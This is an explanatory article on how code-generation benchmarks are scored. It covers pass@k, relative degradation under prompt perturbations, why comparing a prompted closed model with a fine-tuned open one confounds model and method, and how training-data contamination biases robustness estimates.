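# Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting as tests of code-generation ability: when comparisons between models are fair

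## How code-writing ability is measured and drawn out

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Much of that text is computer code, so the model can also write programs. A user describes a function in a prompt, the text given to the model, and the model continues it with code. Researchers measure this ability by running the code against tests. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is whatever someone does to bring out a model's ability. The main kinds are prompting, which changes only the input text, and fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Comparisons sometimes prompt one model and fine-tune another, often because a company lets outsiders prompt its model but not train it.

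### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@k

OpenAI released the HumanEval benchmark in 2021 together with Codex, a model from its GPT family that it had trained further on public code from the website GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe 164 Python problems, which they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem has a function signature (its name and inputs), a docstring (a description in plain language inside the code) and several unit tests, 7.7 on average, which check the output for particular inputs. The model gets the signature and docstring and has to write the body. An invented problem of the same form looks like this:

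```python
def count_vowels(text):
    """Return the number of vowels in text, ignoring case.
    >>> count_vowels("Apple")
    2
    """
```

A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. Scoring programs by their resemblance to a reference solution works badly because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues also found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

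The other common benchmark is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes it as 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, each with a description, a reference solution and three tests. Many studies use only part of it. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) tests on 427 of the problems and *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses 257, so two "MBPP scores" may come from different sets of problems.

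HumanEval and MBPP are now easy for strong models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports scores for eight recent models on HumanEval+, which adds further tests to the same 164 HumanEval problems. The scores ranged from 90.7% to 95.2%, a difference of about seven problems, with Claude Opus 5 at 95.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 94.8%. A program has to pass the original tests as well as the new ones, so the same programs would score at least as high on plain HumanEval. On a set of multi-step business tasks in the same paper, the eight models ranged from 19% to 67%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than the noise, and it gives HumanEval as an example. There is less evidence for MBPP, but *How Many Tries Does It Take?* describes both benchmarks as relatively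 easy by 2025 standards.

The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. One could draw k programs for each problem and count the problems with a success, but that estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n (200 in their paper), count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, all fail. Averaging over the problems gives the benchmark score.

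If 3 of 10 programs are correct, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 at k = 1, which is the share of correct programs. At k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs, and 21 of them use only the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that treating 0.30 as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, is a biased way to estimate pass@5. Studies of robustness mostly report pass@1, but they don't all obtain it in the same way. Liu and colleagues use the model's single most likely program instead of averaging over several.

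### Prompting and fine-tuning

In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the problem without separate solved examples. For the vowel problem, the prompt is only the code above. The line showing that "Apple" gives 2 is part of the problem, so a zero-shot prompt can still contain an example of input and output. In few-shot prompting, the researcher puts a few other problems above this one, each with a working body, and the model tends to continue the pattern. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change, so the examples have no effect on a later prompt that leaves them out.

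Researchers use these terms loosely. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, a set of harder, contest-style programming problems, and used "1-shot" for a prompt with one input-output pair added as a hint about format. The hint was meant to compensate for Codex not being fine-tuned on APPS, since they compared it with GPT-Neo, an open-weight model that had been. On the introductory problems, Codex reached 4.1% at pass@1 and GPT-Neo 3.9%. But Codex had 12 billion weights and GPT-Neo 2.7 billion, so we can't use these scores to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the fine-tuning.

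Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task. Each training item pairs a problem x with a reference solution y. The training software computes the probability that the model assigns to each token of the solution, given the problem and the tokens before it, and then nudges the weights so as to reduce the loss

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights over many steps to make the reference solution more probable, which lowers the loss. The changes to the weights persist, so they affect the model's output on every later prompt.

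Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. It needs a lot of memory, because the training software stores several extra numbers for every weight that it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has d rows and m columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The rank r is a small number that the researcher picks, and α sets the size of the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At r = 16, the two small matrices together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Because the correction can only take a restricted form, a LoRA run may not reach the same result as a full run on the same data.

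Researchers often choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning based on the hardware they have. Liu and colleagues had few GPUs, so they used LoRA (r = 16, α = 32) on three models with 2 to 7 billion weights and full fine-tuning on two smaller ones. Even within this one study, "fine-tuned" therefore refers to two different procedures, depending on model size.

### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, by sending prompts and getting text back. They can't inspect the weights or the training data, and usage limits and prices restrict how many prompts they can send. Some owners have sold fine-tuning as a service for particular models, but the owner sets the terms and keeps the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as StarCoder or Code Llama, keep a fixed copy of it, and fine-tune it by any method their hardware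 allows.

The label "open-weight" describes what outsiders could do with a model, but a given study may do less. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* ran its open-weight models through a hosting company's free service and only prompted them. Prompting both open and closed models is a good way to put them on the same footing. A study that prompts the closed model and fine-tunes the open one changes both the model and the elicitation method.

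### Capability and measured performance

A model's measured performance under one particular set-up can fall short of its capability, which is what it can do under some suitable elicitation. Chen and colleagues made this distinction in 2021, when they separated a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but does something else. They found that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code, and that the gap grew with the size of the model. A plausible reason is that a model trained to continue text will continue bad code with more bad code.

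Details of the test setup can also lower a score. *One Success Isn't Reliability* retested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model that a public leaderboard lists at 70.7% on HumanEval+. The model scored 65.9% when prompted directly and 69.5% in the paper's test environment, which also gave it a tool for reporting problems. On two tasks in that environment, it called the reporting tool and returned no code. Both counted as failures, though they don't show whether the model could have written the functions.

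The Codex paper also gives a clear example of fine-tuning raising a score. The 12-billion-weight Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem. Code on GitHub includes configuration files, scripts and class definitions, and Chen and colleagues suspected that this mixture suited Codex poorly to writing single functions from docstrings. They collected about 10,000 problems from contest and interview-practice websites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, discarded any problem that Codex failed in all of 100 attempts, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7%, a gain of about nine points with no change in the size or design of the network. Both scores are low by current standards.

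It is hard to say how much of that gain was new skill. Given 100 attempts per problem, the original Codex already solved about 72%, so it could probably already solve many of the problems that Codex-S solved at the first attempt. With 100 attempts, Codex-S solved 77.5%, a smaller gain than with one attempt. But averaged over all the model sizes in the paper, the gain was larger with 100 attempts (15.1 points) than with one (6.5 points), which looks more like learning. Fine-tuning seems to have both taught the models new skill and drawn out skill they already had.

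It is risky to treat any single score as a measure of a model's capability, because a prompted score can understate what the model could do and a fine-tuned score can include skill that the original model never had. Exposure to the test problems during training can inflate either score. *One Success Isn't Reliability* does not rule out such exposure for HumanEval, whose problems have been public since 2021.

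### Perturbations and relative degradation

A perturbation is a controlled change to a programming problem that should leave its correct solution the same. If the score falls after the change, the model was sensitive to something that shouldn't have mattered, or at least that is the usual reading. Four changes to the vowel problem show the range:

| Change | Result | What the prompt loses |
|---|---|---|
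| Rename the function | `count_vowels` becomes `f` | A cue that the docstring repeats |
| Remove a keyword | "Return the number in text, ignoring case" | A cue that the function's name repeats |
| Add typing errors | "Retrun the numbre of vowels in text" | Nothing that a reader can't restore |
| Rephrase the sentence | "Given some text, count its vowels in either case" | Nothing |

Typing errors and rephrasing leave all the information in a problem description intact. In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) report that StarCoder solved a HumanEval problem that asks for the number of distinct characters in a string, regardless of case. When the word "it" appeared twice in a row in the description, StarCoder wrote a program that ignored the instruction about case. Any programmer would read both versions the same way, so this failure shows that the model is brittle.

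Removing a cue is another matter, even when the cue is redundant. With the name `f` the vowel problem is still fully specified, but the model now has one source for the word "vowels" where it had two. A fall in the score then shows that the model leaned on the name, which is a reasonable thing to lean on, and a human programmer might slow down as well. Removing both cues breaks the problem. All that remains is that "Apple" gives 2, which fits counting the letter p just as well as counting vowels. The correct solution is no longer determined, so the change has stopped being a perturbation. (Renaming `count_vowels` to `number_of_vowels`, on the other hand, loses nothing, so the kind of edit doesn't settle which group a change belongs to.)

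Studies also differ in perturbation level, which is how much of a problem, or what share of a data set, the researcher has altered. A single typing error changes a larger share of a typical description in MBPP than in HumanEval, because MBPP's descriptions are shorter. Chen, Li and colleagues count about 18 words per description in the 427 MBPP problems they used, compared with 47 in HumanEval.

To express the damage, Liu and colleagues use relative degradation (RD), the share of the original score that the perturbation removes:

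RD = (pass@k on original problems − pass@k on perturbed problems) / pass@k on original problems

An RD of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the model no longer solves anything. RD is negative if the score goes up. A fall from 80% to 72% gives an RD of 0.10, while a fall from 30% to 22%, also eight points, gives 0.27.

Dividing by the original score makes strong and weak models easier to compare, but it also makes the measure depend on elicitation, since anything that raises the original score shrinks the RD for a given loss. Suppose a perturbation lowered the HumanEval scores of Codex and Codex-S by five points each, or about eight problems. Codex would have an RD of 0.17 and Codex-S 0.13, so the fine-tuned model would look more robust even though both had lost the same number of problems.

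## Why examples in a prompt cannot stand in for training on altered problems

Relative degradation (RD) depends on elicitation, so when a study prompts one model and fine-tunes another, a difference in RD doesn't establish a difference between the models. Suppose a study prompts a closed model, A, and fine-tunes an open-weight model, B, on problems with the same sorts of alteration as the test (perturbation-aware fine-tuning). If A loses more of its score than B on the altered test, we can't conclude that A is less robust, however large the difference is.

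### One comparison, two differences

S(m, e, ℓ) is the score of model m under elicitation e (the method and the examples it uses) at perturbation level ℓ, where ℓ = 0 means the original problems. RD(m, e) is the share of S(m, e, 0) that the model loses at a given perturbation level.

The study measures RD(A, prompted) and RD(B, tuned). The difference between them is the sum of two effects:

model effect = RD(A, prompted) − RD(B, prompted)

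method effect = RD(B, prompted) − RD(B, tuned)

The researcher wants the model effect, which compares A and B under the same method. But the model effect and the method effect both contain RD(B, prompted), which the study never measured. This term cancels when the two effects are added, so the same observed difference could come from a large model effect and a small method effect, the reverse, or two large effects with opposite signs.

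The model effect may also depend on the method. Calculating it from the other missing condition, as RD(A, tuned) − RD(B, tuned), would give the same answer only if fine-tuning changed both models' RDs by the same amount. Otherwise, model and method interact, and the study has only one observed difference from which to estimate three unknowns: the model effect, the method effect and their interaction.

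Collecting more data under the same conditions doesn't help. With ten thousand test problems, the observed difference would have a tiny margin of error, but we still couldn't tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the method. Regression fails for the same reason. Every row of data for A is also a row for "prompted", so the two explanatory variables are identical and the software can't estimate separate coefficients for them. The researcher has to measure a missing condition or assume its result.

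The mixed comparison can help a company choose between a service that it can only prompt and an open model that it has already fine-tuned. The company can test both systems as they are on messy requests and pick the better one. But the result reflects both the model and how it was prepared, so the ranking may change if someone prompts B or fine-tunes A.

### An invented example

Suppose A, prompted with a few examples, solves 80% of the original problems and 56% of the altered ones, while B, fine-tuned on altered problems, solves 40% and 37%. All the numbers here are invented. A has an RD of 0.30 and B of about 0.08, so A seems to lose roughly four times as large a share of its score. The table shows two possible sets of results for the missing conditions, in italics.

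| Case | Elicitation | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompted | 80% → 56% (RD 0.30) | *38% → 12% (RD 0.68)* | A |
| 1 | Fine-tuned on altered problems | *82% → 80% (RD 0.02)* | 40% → 37% (RD 0.08) | A |
| 2 | Prompted | 80% → 56% (RD 0.30) | *36% → 33% (RD 0.08)* | B |
| 2 | Fine-tuned on altered problems | *81% → 66% (RD 0.19)* | 40% → 37% (RD 0.08) | B |

In case 1, B was very fragile until it trained on altered problems, and A hardly loses anything after the same training. In case 2, B was sturdy from the start, perhaps because it solves only the easiest problems, where even a damaged description leaves little doubt about what the function should do. Both cases produce the same measured scores, so we can't determine from the scores which one is true.

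Which model is more robust can also depend on whether the models are fine-tuned or prompted. If A behaves as in case 1 when fine-tuned, and B as in case 2 when prompted, then A is more robust under fine-tuning and B is more robust under prompting, so neither is more robust overall.

Assuming that training on altered problems never raises a model's RD doesn't settle this comparison, because both cases satisfy the assumption. But it would settle one that came out the other way. If A had an RD of 0.05 when prompted and B had 0.08 after fine-tuning, then B's RD when prompted would be at least 0.08 and A's after fine-tuning at most 0.05, so A would be more robust under either method. Under this assumption, a mixed comparison can therefore show that one model is more robust only if that model was the one prompted. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, since Liu and colleagues found only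 that such training usually lowered RD.

Adjusting for the original scores, since A starts at 80% and B at 40%, can also mislead, as research on image recognition shows. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined a measure that uses a line fitted through many models to predict a model's accuracy on a changed test from its accuracy on an ordinary one. A model counts as robust if it beats the prediction. They compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs with captions. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ordinary test came from YFCC. In each case, the mismatch between the ordinary test and the models'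 training data lowered their ordinary scores, which lowered the predictions they had to beat.

Shi and colleagues got more consistent results by predicting from both ordinary tests at once. In a similar comparison on small images, the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one changed test shrank from 3.9 percentage points to 0.6. But they fitted the prediction using 148 models with known training data, some trained on mixtures of the two collections, and outsiders can't produce a comparable set for a closed model.

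### The full design

To separate the effects, a study has to give both models the same set of preparations:

| Preparation | Examples used | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | Each model's starting point |
| Few-shot prompt | Clean | The effect of seeing solved problems |
| Few-shot prompt | Altered | The further effect of seeing alterations |
| Fine-tuning | Clean | The effect of training on the task |
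| Fine-tuning | Altered | The further effect of training on alterations |

Two models with five preparations each give ten versions, and testing each version on the original problems and three perturbation levels gives 40 scores. Several levels are necessary because the ranking of the versions can change from one level to another. A prompt might be enough to handle one typing error per problem but not typing errors, renamed functions and rephrased sentences all at once. The study should also repeat each few-shot condition with different examples and each fine-tuning run with different random seeds. Holding one kind of alteration back from all the preparation data would help show whether a model has become more tolerant in general or only of the alterations in that data.

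If the prompt contains five examples and the fine-tuning set contains thousands, the measured difference between prompting and fine-tuning also includes the effect of having more data. One solution is to fine-tune twice, once on the prompt's examples and once on the full set.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) ran a matched comparison of this kind on judgements about pairs of sentences. Earlier studies had suggested that prompted models coped better than fine-tuned ones with unfamiliar test data, but most had prompted very large models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, and fine-tuned much smaller ones, such as RoBERTa-large with 350 million. Mosbach and colleagues used the same seven models and the same number of examples for both methods (16 in the main experiments), and repeated the tests with ten different draws of examples.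 The two methods then generalised about equally well, and fine-tuning often did better. The models are old and the task isn't programming, so the result is little guide to how current code models would rank. It does show that differences between models had been mistaken for a difference between methods, and the opposite mistake is possible when models are tested by different methods.

For code, Liu and colleagues come closest to the full design. They test the same open-weight models without fine-tuning, after clean fine-tuning and after perturbation-aware fine-tuning, on both original and altered problems. Their comparison includes 198 fine-tuned versions. They have no few-shot condition and no closed model, so they can show the effect of the training data but not how prompting compares with fine-tuning. Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to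 Finding Biases in Code Generation*, include a closed model, Codex, but fine-tune only small open ones.

Some of the missing conditions are easy to add. Outsiders usually can't fine-tune A, but they can always prompt B. Giving B the same prompt as A provides RD(B, prompted), which makes it possible to calculate the model effect under prompting. Researchers who have already fine-tuned B have little excuse for omitting this test.

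### Why a short prompt covers so few alterations

A researcher who can't fine-tune model A might instead put altered problems and their correct solutions in its prompt, but this gives the model far less to learn from. Liu and colleagues fine-tune on 30,087 programming instructions with answers and use nine kinds of change. Three affect characters (inserted typing errors, swapped letters, changed case), three affect words (added synonyms, substituted synonyms, different word endings) and three affect whole sentences (translation into another language and back, past tense, future tense). If a set of that size were divided evenly among the nine kinds, it would hold more than 3,300 examples of each.

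During fine-tuning, the model trains on thousands of garbled descriptions, each paired with a correct solution. The problem and the damage differ from one item to the next. Changes to the model that help with many items add up, and one such change is to rely less on spelling or tense.

A prompt with five examples can show five of the nine kinds of alteration once each. It can cover an even smaller share of the combinations, since nine kinds make 36 pairs and 84 triples, although a few kinds exclude each other, such as past and future tense. The more alterations a test problem has, the less it resembles any example in the prompt. The model also has to infer from five examples that it should ignore the alterations, when the examples may share other features, such as topic or coding style.

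Examples don't always improve code generation. *PROBE* (2026) added one solved example to prompts in five programming languages, and pass@1 changed by no more than 0.01 in any language. The original prompts already specified input and output formats in detail, so the example had little to add. Examples that mostly teach format may raise scores on both original and altered problems without making the model less sensitive to the alterations.

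Altering the examples might even make them less useful. When *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) removed descriptive variable names from examples, performance fell by up to 30 percentage points. Changes to formatting mattered much less. A researcher who renames things in the examples to prepare the model for renamed functions in the test could therefore lose some of the examples' benefit. This is a guess, because the paper changed variables in the example code, while most perturbations change the problem description.

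The choice of examples matters as well. *S* (2025) chose examples for competition problems by matching keywords, and in most cases the examples either didn't help or made the results worse. *CL4SE* (2026) tried one to five examples. On hard problems, no number was clearly best. One model did best with five, and the scores of two others rose and fell erratically.

Even the order of the examples affects accuracy. *OptiSeq* (2025) tested all six orders of three examples on writing sequences of calls to software services, a task related to code generation. Accuracy varied by about 12 percentage points, and in a separate test on news articles the best order differed between models and between test items. So the same prompt may not suit two models equally well. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of order from the effect of which examples are chosen. It reorders a fixed set of examples,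 then swaps in new sets under a fixed ordering rule (alphabetical, for generation tasks). A robustness study could do the same and report the spread of RDs.

Twelve points would be half of A's 24-point drop in the invented example. Some of that variation would cancel out, because the researcher would use the same prompt for original and altered problems. But if an unlucky order hurts performance more on the altered problems than on the originals, the researcher will record the difference as fragility. Fine-tuning can also be unstable and sensitive to its starting conditions, as Mosbach and colleagues note, though Liu and colleagues saw only minor differences between five random seeds.

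### Whether hundreds of examples close the gap

Prompts no longer have to be short. GPT-3's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, and Mosbach and colleagues couldn't fit even 32 examples of one task into a window of that size. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) puts GPT-4o's window at 128,000 tokens and describes studies in which "many-shot" prompts, with hundreds or thousands of examples, did substantially better than few-shot ones. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that one such study found less sensitivity to the order of the examples. If these results held for altered programming problems, they would answer several of the objections to prompting.

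The evidence on code is less encouraging. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) had three of Google's Gemini models produce 90,000 translations of programs between six languages, with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 examples in the prompt. Their "Pass@1" is the share of translations that compile, a weaker standard than passing tests. With no examples, it was 53.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 57.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both reached 61.8% with 25 examples, then declined, and with 625 examples some models were back near their starting point. The share of translations that passed all the tests also fell from its peak. Compilation errors were rarer with a few examples, but more programs crashed or gave wrong answers with hundreds.

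This evidence is limited because the models are old by the standards of late 2026 and translating a program differs from writing one from a description. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also picked their examples at random, and they suspect that closely related ones would reduce the decline.

Other tasks show a similar pattern but peak at different points. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on writing whole projects in Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. All the models did best with two examples. Each example was a whole project, so adding a third made the prompt very long. In translation between human languages, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) found that the gains levelled off at about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, although the context window allowed a million. Quality fell as the prompt approached that limit.

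The type of task may explain some of the variation. *AdapShot* cites a distinction between tasks where the model can rely on the few examples most like the question and those where it must use all of them. Models handled 64,000 tokens on the first type, but some got worse at 16,000 on the second. Solving a rephrased test problem might be the first type if the prompt contains a close match, but learning to tolerate nine kinds of change in any combination sounds more like the second.

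*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the prompt did as well as tuning on 5,000 instances. But as the amount of data grew, tuning kept improving and prompting got worse. A prompt can therefore stand in for a small training run, but it is a poor substitute for a large one.

The size of the training set is another obstacle. The 625-example prompts of Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues averaged about 556,000 tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or 890 per example, and cost 21 times as much per translation as the 25-example prompts. At 890 tokens each, the 30,087 examples of Liu and colleagues would take up nearly 27 million tokens. Even at 150 tokens each, which might be enough for short functions, they would take up 4.5 million.

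None of these studies filled a prompt with altered programming problems and measured the effect on RD, so a well-chosen set of several hundred might work. To compare models, though, the researcher would still need to give B the same prompt.

### What a closed model has already seen

A may have been prepared by more than its prompt, which the argument so far has ignored. Its owner has already trained it on data that outsiders can't inspect, and that data may include the benchmark, reworded versions of it, or problems with the same kinds of alteration. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that only nine of 30 language models had reported the overlap between their training data and the tests. Four of those nine had released their training data under open licences, and five had published their methods and statistics. Without the data, outsiders can't measure the overlap directly.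 Many open-weight models have the same problem, since publishing the weights doesn't reveal what the model trained on, but researchers using them at least control the last stage of training.

A model that has memorised the original problems can look very fragile when those problems are altered. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) demonstrate this in *DyCodeEval* by fine-tuning models on benchmark problems. They then use another language model to rewrite each problem, changing the setting but keeping the underlying task. For example, a request to split a string into words becomes one to process social media posts for a recommendation system. They compare pass@3 on the original problems with the chance of at least one success across three rewritten versions.

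Before the leak, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.22 on the original problems and 0.17 on the rewritten ones. Afterwards it scored 0.82 and 0.13. If we treat the two measures as comparable, its RD rose from 0.23 to 0.84. Most of the increase comes from the inflated original score, since the score on rewritten problems fell by only four points. A researcher who didn't know about the leak would see a strong model whose score collapses when the wording changes. The experiment is an extreme case, and the rewriting goes further than most perturbations. In a manual check, about 5% of the rewritten problems weren't consistent with the originals. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) found the same pattern on a different code benchmark, where fine-tuning on the test problems raised the score on the fixed version but had almost no effect on one of the altered versions.

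Overlap between training data and a benchmark can also make a model look more robust. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a benchmark problem in different words, or a more general task that covers it. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest, and found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem. The usual filters mainly detect matching text. Even combined, the filters tested removed only 0.57% of the MBPP equivalents. A developer can therefore filter its data in good faith and still train on reworded test problems.

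Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or reworded versions of half of the MBPP problems they used:

| Training data | MBPP, half used in training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies helped mostly with the half of the problems that the model had trained on. Reworded versions helped about equally with both halves and raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The study didn't alter the test problems, but a model that has trained on many wordings of a task would probably lose less when a test rewords it again. If a prompted closed model beats a fine-tuned open one, then, the closed model may have been better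 prepared, which weakens the one inference that a mixed comparison seemed to allow.

The bias can therefore go in either direction. In the invented example, A's fall from 80% to 56% could mean that it had memorised some of the original problems, and the drop would then overstate its fragility. Or A may have trained on similar alterations, without which its score would have fallen further. Fine-tuning B on altered problems makes it look less fragile, while fine-tuning it on clean problems close to the benchmark could make it look more fragile, by raising its score on the original problems more than on the altered ones.

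Evaluators also can't correct for overlap by subtracting a standard amount from every score. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the contaminated cases from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and recalculated the scores of the ten leading entries. Each entry lost more than 20% of its score on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, but less than 10% on bugs that take up to an hour. A correction that worked for easy problems would therefore be too small for hard ones, and outsiders usually don't know which problems to correct for when a model is closed.

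## Tests that change only the prompt

Outsiders can test the robustness of any closed model by altering coding problems, sending them to the model's service and checking the programs it returns. This test measures how the model behaves under the researcher's chosen prompts. It can't show whether a little adaptation, such as a short fine-tuning run on altered problems, would remove a weakness.

Researchers may leave out training even when they have access to the model. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) developed AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest programming problems, but they reported in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that they could not retrain on altered descriptions, so they sampled programs from models they had already trained. When a score falls in such a test, the altered description may have lost useful information, or it may just look unlike the descriptions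 in the training data. Retraining would help separate these explanations because it would make the altered style familiar but couldn't restore missing information.

### Irrelevant code before the problem

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, left each HumanEval problem as it was and put an unrelated function in front of it. The function consisted of the signature and docstring of another HumanEval problem, followed by one useless line, such as `pass`, `return False` or a command to print "Hello world!". (Mouselinos and colleagues later altered function names and keywords instead.)

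Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems. With the extra function in front, it solved between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on which of five useless lines the function contained. It copied the useless line into its answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 4.5% on the original prompts. It copied `return False` in about two-thirds of its answers, even where this contradicted the output type in the signature.

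Jones and Steinhardt gave the same prompts to CodeGen, an open-weight model from Salesforce, without fine-tuning it. It copied the line 70.7% of the time. Its RD ranged from 0.57 to 0.94, compared with 0.68 to 0.93 for Codex. CodeGen lost a larger share of its score than Codex did with three of the five lines and a smaller share with the other two, so neither was clearly more robust.

Both models are old, and the result can be interpreted more charitably. The extra function looks like an example in a few-shot prompt, except that its body is useless, and Codex continued the pattern. A model that ignored the earlier function would do better on this test but might also learn less from good examples.

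A second experiment suggests that simple copying is not the whole explanation. Jones and Steinhardt put a faulty attempt at the same problem before the problem itself in the prompt. The attempt began with lines from the correct solution and ended with a loop that printed the function's inputs. When the attempt contained at least one correct line, Codex wrote the start of that loop in 32% to 61% of its answers. Some of those answers were correct, so Codex had sometimes worked the irrelevant loop into a valid program.

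### Requiring every altered version to pass

A random alteration can turn out mild or severe, so one altered version per problem may give a misleading score. ReCode, a robustness benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in 2022, deals with this by making several versions of each problem and counting the problem as solved only if the model solves all of them. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, use this worst-case measure with five versions and one program per version:

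robust pass = problems solved in all five versions / all problems

Their "robust drop" is RD with robust pass as the score on the altered problems. A robust pass requires the model to solve all five altered versions, whereas the original score requires it to solve only one problem. Suppose the alterations have no effect, and a model has an independent 90% chance of solving any version. It will solve all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), for a robust drop of 0.34. The measure therefore counts random variation as fragility. Rabbi and colleagues describe their procedure as greedy, meaning that the model always picks the most likely token, but they also report a temperature of 0.2, which allows some randomness.

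They also report a looser score that requires three of the five versions to pass. With renamed functions in Java, CodeGen-6B-Multi had a robust drop of 0.68 under the strict rule and 0.26 under the looser one.

One remedy is to also ask the original question five times and hold the model to the same standard. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson asked questions repeatedly in this way in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. They wrote 60 question templates, such as one for summing the even numbers between two positions in a list, and filled in different values. New values change the correct solution, so these aren't perturbations, but the difficulty should stay about the same. For each question, they recorded whether a model answered correctly at least once and whether it did so every time.

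They tested 22 models, including closed ones, and all of them had gaps. On many templates, a model could handle some values but not others. Setting the temperature to zero made some models more consistent but had little effect on overall accuracy. A researcher who used the worst-case measure could therefore make a model look more robust by changing only the temperature.

Rabbi and colleagues tested six open-weight models in Java, C++ and JavaScript by changing the docstrings, function names, code syntax and layout in their prompts. All the models lost performance, and larger ones weren't reliably more robust. When CodeGen-6B-Multi had the first half of a JavaScript solution in its prompt, it completed 44% of the problems. Adding a blank line after that code cut the worst-case score to 18%, although the line removes no information. Other results rest on very few problems. InCoder-1B solved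 only 2% of the original Java problems, or about three out of 164, so we can't conclude much from its robust drops in that language.

Some of the docstring changes may also change the meaning. For example, inserting synonyms turned "an input list of strings" into "an input stimulation list of strings". Two annotators rated the similarity of 300 pairs of prompts at about 0.95 out of 1 on average. Their agreement beyond chance was weak, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.06 and 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though kappa tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are high.

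Rabbi and colleagues then had a language model repair the altered docstrings before passing them to the code models. The repairs helped only slightly with simple changes and sometimes made results worse when the changes affected word choice. That isn't very surprising, because a model interpreting "stimulation" may change the problem's meaning.

Prompt-only tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a new prompt restores a lost score, the model must already have been able to solve those problems. If the new prompt fails, as it did here, a different prompt or some fine-tuning might still work.

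### Asking for reasoning before code

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt that asked only for code with one that asked for pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) and then code. The comparison used 210 problems from MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) and 298 from BigCodeBench, whose tasks are longer and closer to everyday programming.

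On unaltered problems, the effect on pass@1 varied between models and benchmarks:

| Model | Benchmark | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | MHPP | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MHPP | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MHPP | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | MHPP | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | MHPP | 55.2% | 49.0% |

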